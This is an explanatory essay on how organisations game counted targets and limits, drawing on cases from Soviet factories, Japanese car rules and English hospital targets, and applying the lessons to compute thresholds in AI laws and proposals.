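Suppose a smooth curve, fitted to the weights away from the steps, predicts 500 cars in each 10-kilogram band around 1,000 kilograms. The records show 900 cars in the first band above the step, and the bands below it are short by 400 in total, so about 400 cars probably gained weight because of the rule. If the shortfall is in the bands just below the step, each car gained only a few kilograms, but if it extends a long way down, some gained much more.

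Ito and Sallee estimate that the actual rules made 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rules exist to reduce, and makes the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash. They roughly estimate the cost of this added danger at $1 billion a year, based on the value that economists put on a life. The later journal version (Ito and Sallee 2018) also concludes that the rules increased vehicle weight.

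Bunching analysis lets an outsider detect a response to a rule without access to anyone's plans, but it cannot show which of the 900 cars would have been lighter. Cars might also cluster at the same weight for another reason, such as a tax that changes there or a habit of designing to round numbers. The method works only where a rule changes in sharp steps. American fuel-economy standards now fall smoothly as the area between a car's wheels increases, which also rewards larger cars but doesn't produce a bunch at any particular size. A regulator also needs many cases near the threshold, which it may not have with AI training runs.

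A second kind of evidence comes from 2009, when the Japanese government began to subsidise individual models that beat a fuel-economy threshold, which again depended on weight. A maker whose model fell just short could improve its fuel economy, add weight, or do some of both. Ito and Sallee compared cars sold in 2008 and 2012 and used these choices to estimate what each change cost. Anderson and Sallee similarly used the ethanol loophole to infer the cost of better engines.

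They then used the costs to simulate other rules, and the results partly support the Japanese design. Under a flat standard, makers of heavy cars would face very high compliance costs, while makers of light cars might have little to do. A standard that loosens as weight rises spreads the work more cheaply, and in the simulation it did better than a flat standard even after accounting for the distortion in weight. A flat standard did better still when makers who beat it could sell their surplus to those who fell short, because trading also spreads the work but doesn't reward added weight.

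### How much a limit can still restrain

In Feenstra's sample of Japanese cars, the number imported fell by 3 per cent between 1980 and 1981, but that number multiplied by the cars' average quality rose by nearly 3 per cent. The quota did limit the number of cars, but it was meant to restrain the competition facing American carmakers, and that kept growing.

Without a quota, that competition would probably have grown faster. Feenstra estimated the difference under several assumptions about how strongly buyers respond to price. If demand falls by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the price of services, his figures imply that the quota kept out about 11 per cent of the cars that America would otherwise have imported, but only 6 per cent of the services. If demand falls by 3 per cent, the figures are about 14 and 9 per cent. Better cars therefore offset between a third and a half of the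 restraint. He estimated that the remaining restraint created between 5,600 and 11,100 jobs in the American car industry, at a time when more than 200,000 of its workers were on indefinite layoff.

The 1922 treaty restrained capital ships more firmly. It required navies to scrap old ships on a fixed schedule and limited their replacements. Cruisers and submarines made up for some of the lost power, but a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns was much weaker than a battleship. When the substitutes became a problem too, the signatories could extend the limits to them, as they did in 1930.

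How far a party can escape a limit also depends on how much function it can fit into one unit. A carmaker can keep adding horsepower and equipment for a long time, at a rising cost. The designers of the *Tomozuru* could add much less, because too many guns and torpedoes make a small ship unsafe in a storm. The Japanese navy completed only 4 of its 20 planned Chidori-class boats and replaced the rest with a new design, the Ōtori class. The new boats had three 120-millimetre guns and three torpedo tubes, one tube fewer than the *Tomozuru* had when it capsized. At a standard displacement of 840 tons, they were too heavy for the exemption.

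## Which conditions make substitution likely, and which checks reduce it?

Authorities often count things without causing substitution. Taken together, the theory and the cases so far suggest six conditions that make it likely, but nobody has tested them as a set.

Substitution is more likely when some qualifying items take much less money or work per counted unit than others. The bolt director would have had no reason to make only heavy bolts if they had taken as much work per tonne as the mixture his customers wanted. When the rule sets a limit instead of a target, the relevant difference is in how much function a party can fit into one counted unit, and how much money or work that takes.

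Substitution is likely when nobody can observe whether the counted items serve their purpose before the report is due. When the British government announced that it had reached 100,000 coronavirus tests a day, some of the kits in the total had not yet come back. Similarly, a road crew is paid before the first frost can show whether the road will hold up.

Substitution is more likely when the people it harms can't refuse the item. Soviet factories usually had to take whatever steel they got. Under a limit, substitution harms the people the limit protects. American carmakers were protected by a limit on the number of Japanese cars imported, but they couldn't turn away Datsuns for having air conditioning.

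Substitution is more likely when the party that reports a number also chooses what goes into it. In the early 1990s, British health authorities were accountable for a "purchaser efficiency index", the amount of approved activity they bought for each pound. John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health think tank, recalls in *Take aim at NHS targets* that some authorities concentrated on the operations that raised the index most. A separate target for each kind of operation would have left them less room to do this.

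Substitution is likely when the party that reports the number also influences what counts. The British government decided for itself that a posted kit counted as a test, and Soviet producers bargained over the "unchanged" price of each new product.

Tying a reward to a single cut-off can make substitution more likely. Suppose a director gets a bonus of 1,000 roubles if he makes 100 tonnes, and he has made 98. The last two tonnes are worth 1,000 roubles to him, whatever they consist of. If he earned 10 roubles for every tonne instead, they would be worth 20 roubles, and he might not bother to make useless ones.

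Substitution requires a difference in cost between items, which gives a party the motive, and a choice of items, which gives it the opportunity. The other conditions affect how much the party gains and whether anyone can stop the substitution.

| Case | Cheap items qualify | Function hidden until too late | Losers can't refuse | Reporter chooses the mix | Reporter influences the definition | Single cut-off |
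|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet sheet steel | yes | partly | yes | yes | little | yes |
| E-waste recycling | yes | partly | yes | yes | unclear | yes |
| British test kits | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Liberian disarmament | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | yes |
| Ethanol cars | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes |
| Japanese car quota | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Chidori torpedo boats | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
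| Japanese weight steps | yes | no | yes | yes | unclear | yes |

People remember these cases because the count went wrong, so the table can't show how often the same conditions hold without substitution. It does suggest that substitution doesn't depend on hiding anything, so finding out about the function helps only if somebody can act on what they learn. Anyone could see that a Toyota Cressida had gained horsepower, and Japanese regulators knew the weight and fuel use of every car that had grown heavier to qualify, but the rules still entitled the carmakers to their credit.

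Cases where one or more of the conditions was missing are a better test of the list.

### Inspectors who could refuse Soviet weapons

Soviet arms factories worked under the same kind of plan as the steel mills, but their main customer could reject goods. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) uses formerly secret army and arms ministry files to study how this worked between the late 1920s and the late 1940s.

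Every Soviet factory had a department that checked its output, but the department answered to the director. At one armament factory, the head of quality control refused to pass defective goods unless the director ordered it in writing. The director gave way but sacked him two months later. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory received a penalty for poor work and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the previous year's plan.

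A reform in 1930 gave the army its own agents in the factories. They could enter any part of the site at any time, read the technical documents, refuse substandard goods and, if necessary, stop production. Only the defence ministry was allowed to pay them, and by the end of the decade it paid them better than the factories paid their own inspectors.

Military agents rejected far more items than the factories' own inspectors did. In the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its own inspectors scrapped 2.74 per cent of them, and the military agent then scrapped another 10.5 per cent. This is good evidence because both looked at the same shell cases and differed mainly in whom they worked for. At two other factories in 1946 and 1947, agents rejected more than 40 per cent of the output.

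This protection required a large staff. The army had two or three thousand agents and support staff in 1938 and 20,281 in 1940. It considered it normal for them to spend no more than half their time on acceptance work, and it refused to merge its several inspection services even when it needed officers at the front.

The agents were weak mainly because an army at war can't go without tanks. In July 1943 they accepted 99 per cent of the tanks the industry supplied, after sending the worst back for repairs. That summer, fewer than 1 in 20 of the tanks one factory presented were free of defects. The historian Arsenii Ermolov attributes 12 per cent of Soviet tank losses during the war to technical faults.

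Markevich and Harrison use a small model to explain why the army went on rejecting goods and the factories went on making bad ones. In each period, the army expects quality to be γ points higher than last time, and it rejects β per cent of the output for every point of shortfall. For each per cent rejected, industry makes its next output α points better than it would have been if nobody checked. Once quality has settled down, the army is always disappointed by exactly γ points, so:

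- share rejected = β × γ
- quality = quality without checks + α × β × γ

Suppose quality would be 60 out of 100 without checks, and γ = 10, β = 2 and α = 0.2. The army then rejects 20 per cent of the output, and quality rises to 64. If it expects an improvement of 20 points instead of 10, quality rises to 68, but it has to reject 40 per cent. Doubling β instead would raise α × β from 0.4 to 0.8, and in the model quality never settles if α × β is more than one half, because industry overreacts to each round of rejections. These figures are invented, but the army had the same difficulty, because rejecting weapons left it with fewer of them.

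The agents' job was to prevent substitution, but they also needed the factories' goodwill, and they kept it by being lenient about delivery dates. Factories often claimed output that they would finish only the following month. The agents must have known, but they rarely reported it, and some signed the false figures. In 1944 an agent and a factory director jointly reported that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 per cent of its April plan, although both knew that the total included part of May's output.

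Agents were also less useful when they had less time. An agent who dealt with boots might cover half a dozen factories or more. A party audit in 1937 found that up to half of the footwear agents had accepted at some factories was substandard.

Most of these files record complaints and disputes, so they probably make Soviet weapons look worse than they were. They still support the idea that a right to refuse goods reduces substitution, provided that the person who uses it works for the buyer and the buyer can tolerate delay.

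### Paying teachers by the day

A count can also work when nobody judges the quality of what it counts. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment with Seva Mandir, a charity that runs one-teacher schools in villages in Rajasthan, India. A school closes when its teacher is absent, and a check just before the experiment found 44 per cent of teachers absent.

In September 2003 the charity gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. These teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to 10 counted days, plus 50 rupees for each additional one. Teachers at 56 other schools still received 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance.

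Researchers visited every school unannounced each month for 30 months and found 21 per cent of the teachers with cameras absent, compared with 42 per cent of the others. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile.

The visitors found no sign that teachers the charity paid for presence turned up but taught less, though Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument gives a reason to expect it. When a school was open, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be in the classroom, to have used the blackboard and to be talking to the children. These are crude signs of teaching, but a visitor could note them before the teacher had time to react.

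Duflo and colleagues think that teaching took little extra effort once the teachers were at school. By coming, they gave up the rest of their day, which they could have spent on their fields or at home. They prepared little, and one said he decided on the day's lessons while walking to school. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, attendance and teaching hardly competed, so rewarding attendance could displace little uncounted effort. The same scheme might do worse in a school where good lessons take hours to prepare.

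The counting rule also made it tiresome to have a day counted without teaching, because a teacher had to gather eight children, come back at least five hours later and gather eight again. The researchers compared 1,337 of their visits with the photographs from the same day. They found substitution in only 54 cases, or 4 per cent, in which the teacher was in both photographs but absent when the visitor came in between.

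A strict rule also excluded some honest work. In 13 per cent of the comparisons, the visitor found the school open but the photographs didn't qualify the teacher for a day's credit, often because they were taken less than five hours apart. Some teachers objected that they got nothing for working 4 hours and 55 minutes.

Even here, the 10-day cut-off changed teachers' behaviour. A teacher who had missed most of the month couldn't get past 10 days, so he gained nothing by coming for the rest of it. When a new month began, attendance rose noticeably among these teachers, but not among those who had already passed 10 days.

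However, a cut-off can save money. The researchers estimated that the charity could have got the same average attendance for 22 per cent less by paying teachers an extra 75 rupees only for each day beyond the 21st. Under the existing rule, the charity paid extra for many days they would have worked anyway.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave health organisations in England, known as trusts, a yearly rating of up to three stars. Managers of badly rated trusts were more likely to lose their jobs. The ratings used about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most, including several for waiting times.

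*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents both large reported improvements and evidence of gaming. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By 2003 the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

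Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned treatment had waited more than a year. The share waiting that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and had generally not improved.

Some of the English figures were false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Without corrections, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but in some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after. This suggests that staff had recorded journeys of eight to nine minutes as shorter. Nine trusts had also wrongly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though in some trusts junior staff were only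 following mistaken procedures.

Other trusts met the targets with accurate figures. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of arrival. Patients were supposed to wait no more than 12 hours on a trolley for a bed, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their emergency departments.

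One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. New and returning patients needed the same doctors, so seeing more new patients meant seeing fewer returning ones. This substitution caused 25 patients to go blind over two years, a figure Bevan and Hood consider an underestimate.

Trusts also had some influence over which emergency calls counted as life-threatening. The share they classed this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and a trust with a narrow definition had fewer calls to reach in eight minutes.

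Patient surveys are a rough check on the official numbers. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients can misjudge a long wait, but the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Ministers also wanted good figures, so they had little reason to check them. But the surveys and the comparison with the other countries make it likely that some of the improvement was real. The targets met nearly all of the conditions for substitution and still seem to have done some good, probably because patients want shorter waits for their own sake, whereas a tonne of heavy bolts is a poorer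 proxy for what a customer needs.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, but the factories chose which one. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

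Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
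4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The changes reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors.

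About six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new arrangement than at plants without it. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings and it reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm could attract customers with a reputation for leniency even if engineers sometimes repeated its work. If nobody repeated the work, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The package nearly doubled the average fee, and the repeat visits cost extra.

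The experiment was about false reporting, so it bears on substitution only indirectly. The engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors had. A plant could in principle dilute its waste with clean water. Both auditor and engineer would then correctly measure a lower concentration, even though the same amount of pollutant reached the river.

Unannounced inspections help prevent one kind of substitution. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The reading would be accurate but a poor guide to the rest of the year. An engineer who arrives without warning is more likely to see how the plant normally runs.

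An inspector's independence from the plant also helps prevent substitution. Even an inspector who examines the bolts instead of weighing them is of little use if the director can fire him, as Soviet directors could fire their heads of quality control.

### What other checks catch and cost

An acceptance test examines items before they count toward the target, so it can reject useless ones even when their weight or number is correct. Testing requires staff and causes delays, and some functions can't be tested in advance. Firing a shell shows whether it worked but uses it up, so the buyer has to test a sample and hope that the rest are similar. A firing range is also only a rough imitation of a battle.

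Using several measures at once is often a cheaper check. Suppose the bolt ministry requires both 100 tonnes and 26 million pieces. With the steel it has, the factory can meet both targets most cheaply by making exactly the mixture of bolts customers need.

This works because there are as many measures as sizes. If the factory also makes 10-gram medium bolts that are a nuisance to make, the director can replace any six of them with one heavy bolt and five light ones. Both sets weigh 60 grams, so neither the total weight nor the total number changes. The ministry needs another measure for each new product, and Soviet industry made tens of thousands of products. Weight and number also don't measure whether the bolts are strong.

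Using several measures can still fail if an authority adds them into one score, because good results on some can hide bad results on others. Bevan and Hood point out that a hospital trust could have three stars and a "scandalously poor" clinical service. One study they cite found no relation between a trust's stars and how well its hospitals treated critically ill adults.

An authority can also avoid revealing in advance what it will measure. Bevan and Hood suggest that it still explain beforehand how it will choose, and that it publish the results afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on.

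Suppose the bolt ministry will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide whether to judge the director by tonnes or by pieces. If he makes only heavy bolts, he will pass on tonnes but fail on pieces. The customers' mixture will pass either way, but takes 24 million more strokes. If he doesn't mind risk, he will choose the mixture when half the penalty for failing is more than the cost of those extra strokes. If heavy bolts had only a one in five chance of failing, the penalty would have to be more than five times that cost.

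Choosing the measure by coin toss takes little effort, but the possible measures must together cover what the product has to do. In this example, it's possible that nobody would ever test the bolts for strength. An authority may also find it hard to punish someone for missing a standard it hadn't told them would apply.

Random visits can turn up problems that nobody thought to measure. Bevan and Hood cite an observation that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely complete a visit without a useful tip from staff. They think a visit might have revealed the high death rate among children after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol in the 1990s, because staff there were distressed about it.

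User reports can also reveal such problems, and they require little from the authority because people use the product anyway. But they usually arrive after the supplier has received credit for the product, and they are incomplete. In 1942 the military agent at a Soviet tank factory heard that one in ten of its new tanks needed repair when it reached the front. He believed that army units were reporting only a quarter of the defects and fixing or putting up with the rest. Users also can't judge everything. A patient knows roughly how long he waited but not whether too many of his surgeon's patients die. A rule that made AI developers publish the results of required safety research would similarly depend on readers who could tell good work from filler.

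Acceptance tests and user reports help much less with a limit, because the user often gains from the substitution. American drivers, for example, had no reason to complain that their Toyotas had too much horsepower. Limiting several quantities at once can still work. The *Tomozuru* would have lost its exemption if the 1930 naval treaty's restrictions on torpedo tubes and speed had applied to ships of its size.

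## What do AI compute thresholds count?

Most laws on advanced AI impose extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, when a model is trained with more than a set amount of compute. Lawmakers care about the abilities, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, and testing every finished model would be slow and expensive.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the policy researchers Heim and Koessler for the usual reasons to count compute. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. A law can state it as a single number, a developer can work it out early, and outsiders can check it.

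Research on "scaling laws" found that models improve predictably as developers use more computation and data. But those developers had no legal reason to keep their totals low, and the correlation may weaken once they do, as the one between colour and taste did in Barzel's apples. Techniques that get more ability out of the same training compute, or add ability after training, also weaken the correlation.

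### Working out the total

A developer can estimate training compute before starting, because it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data anyway. The size is the number of *parameters*, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, then performs about four more operations to work out how to adjust it.

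Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, which the same model would cross at about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, fewer than for the 70-billion-parameter model.

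An outsider can check the estimate against the hardware. If a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in a little over nine months. A developer that claims to have stayed below 10^25 would have to explain how it used the chips for the rest of the year.

### The rules and their numbers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on developers of models below the threshold.

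The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use a much lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers of general-purpose models at this level have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of the training data.

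California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's law requires developers above the threshold to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comparable law, but its members had proposed several. A bill from 2025 would have the Department of Energy test any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a "frontier model", also set at 10^26,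 largely matches those in the state laws.

That draft led to the *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers) or other substantial modification. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, every developer above the trigger would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

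The FRONTIER Act adds duties for larger developers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a plan for managing risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also have a licensed organisation judge whether its precautions are good enough.

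| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute trigger | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | in use | 10^23, as an indication | none |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | in force | 10^25 | none |
| California's SB 53 | in force | 10^26 | revenue, for heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | proposed | 10^26 | revenue and spending, for heavier duties |
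| Anthropic's framework | company proposal | 10^25 | revenue or spending |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by the powers they would give the government. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under SAFE, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set bounds on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or on the "inputs to the development" of those models. Compute is an obvious candidate for such an input, and a limit on it would give developers the same reason to get more out of each operation that Japanese carmakers had to get more out of each exported car.

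### Which proposal did David Sacks mean?

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff. Sacks argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for more advanced systems, a cost that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

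EconoTimes does not name the proposal, but it was very probably one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The remarks followed an appeal for federal legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Six weeks earlier, Sacks had published a post, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", attacking a draft bill that Anthropic had written and shown to members of Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the draft represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework.

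In that framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a trigger of 10^25 operations, but a developer would be covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earned $20 million and spent $200 million would have no duties under the framework.

Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a bare cutoff of 10^25, like the EU's, than against the framework. He may have been objecting to something else in the draft, and its terms may have changed by the time he spoke, since Anthropic had promised on 20 October to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). His October post said only that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass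 10^25, and the framework will have to rely mostly on its revenue and spending tests to keep small ones out.

### What goes into the count

The formula covers one training run, but developers do much more to make a model. They may use *synthetic data*, which is text that another model has generated, or *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. They also abandon some runs. Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which of these activities the rule counts.

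In an invented example, a developer uses the following numbers of operations, in units of 10^24, so that the EU's trigger is 10.

| Activity | Operations | Final run only | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 | no | not named | yes | yes |
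| Abandoned runs | 4 | no | not named | not named | yes |
| Training the teacher model | 6 | no | not named | not named | yes |
| Tests for weapons risks | 0.5 | no | not named | not named | no |
| Total of the activities marked "yes" | | 8 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 20.5 |

The EU column follows the Act's preamble, which counts activities meant to improve the model before release and gives the first three as examples. The same project totals 8 or 20.5 depending on what is counted, even though every figure is accurate. If the rule covered only the final run, the developer could shift work from that run to the teacher model and report a lower total for an equally capable model.

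Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as a real case of a narrow count. Its developer put the direct cost at under $6 million. Casper and colleagues say this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned heavily from. The case shows how far a narrow count can understate a project's cost. It isn't evidence of evasion, because no law gave DeepSeek a reason to report a low number.

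They propose seven principles for the accounting:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs of a project, including teacher models and abandoned runs. This settles whether work counts if it wasn't part of the final run.
2. Leave out free, open resources that others made. A developer that downloads an open model often can't find out what it took to train, and everyone else can download it too. But a developer could exploit this by publishing its own half-trained model and then continuing from it as if it had cost nothing. Regulators might therefore still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months.
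3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data. Otherwise a developer close to the trigger would have a reason to skip it.
4. Allow reasonable estimates. A developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how many operations its queries took, but can estimate them from the price.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check. Some research helps several models at once, so no rule can settle every case in advance, but the developer would have to justify its choices in writing.
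6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and apply the duties if a developer crosses either. Text from a model is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while text from human experts is expensive and takes none. A developer that faces only one threshold can switch from one kind to the other.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months, so that they keep up with the technology.

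The first principle closes the largest gap, but it also includes wasted compute. If two developers make equally good models, but one has to restart three times because of software faults, that developer may cross the threshold while the other does not. The full count is also harder to know in advance, because developers don't plan how many runs they will abandon, and compute was chosen partly because it could be known early.

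The third principle could create a new loophole. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "safetywashing", which here means presenting work that makes a model more capable as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification for each exemption, so much would depend on the auditor's judgment. They haven't tested the principles on a real developer's accounts, and they leave the detailed standards to later work.

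According to Casper and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, recommends counting only the end-to-end training of the model, leaving out abandoned branches and repeated calculations. This is easier to apply than a broader count and doesn't penalise failed experiments, but it would let developers choose which work to report.

### When one company modifies another's model

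Many companies modify a model that someone else trained. The EU guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk.

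For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third is about 1.26 × 10^25 operations. A company could spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations modifying it without meeting this indicator, although training a new model with the same number would cross the EU's trigger. The rule spares the many small companies that adapt large models slightly, but it also allows more operations for modifying a larger model. This is a weakness because the trigger is meant to identify the largest models, and a modest amount of extra training can change what they do. Casper and colleagues note that SB 1047, a failed California bill of 2024, dealt with this by setting a second threshold for additional work on a model already covered.

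The FRONTIER Act is less clear about modified models. It adds the original training run to whatever the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", but doesn't say whether the same company must have done both. On one reading, a student who uses a laptop to fine-tune a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model. On another, a company counts only its own operations, so it could add almost 10^26 to a large open model before the Act applied. Casper and colleagues' second principle supports leaving out the other company's operations, though they suggest that regulators may want special rules when the original model was already above the threshold.

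### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute triggers, including Heim and Koessler, answer many of these objections by saying that the trigger only identifies which models to examine, and that a developer's obligations then depend on tests of what its model can do.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 20 of them are above the compute threshold. Eight of the 200 are dangerous, 6 above the threshold and 2 below it. The threshold is a crude measure, but it works well here. Regulators who test only the 20 models above it will find 6 dangerous models and clear the other 14, for a tenth of the cost of testing all 200.

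The tests correct only one kind of mistake, though. They clear the 14 harmless models, but nobody tests the 2 dangerous ones below the trigger. If developers then redesign 3 other dangerous models to stay just under it, the regulators will test 17 models, find 3 dangerous ones and miss 5. Their records will look better because fewer of the models they test will be dangerous.

Developers' incentive to avoid a compute threshold depends on the duties it triggers. Reporting on a new model costs little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold that triggers only a report gives a developer little reason to make a worse model. A licence requirement that could delay a release by months would give a much stronger reason.

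A filter also needs a way to catch the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the trigger, if somebody notices it. Anthropic concedes in its framework that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that adding a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but it allows them only to raise the numbers. If a dangerous model could be trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

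### Revenue and research spending

Thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending have some advantages over compute thresholds. Accountants already audit revenue, and a company rarely wants to earn less just to avoid a rule. A revenue test also spares small firms, which was Sacks's concern. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave two example thresholds, annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Anthropic's 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million.

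Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, because a company may give a powerful model away, use it only internally or spend years developing it before selling anything. Spending tests are meant to cover such companies. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the FRONTIER Act's test because it covers laboratories with "modest revenue and enormous spend", and the author hopes it will reveal what the secretive start-up SSI is doing.

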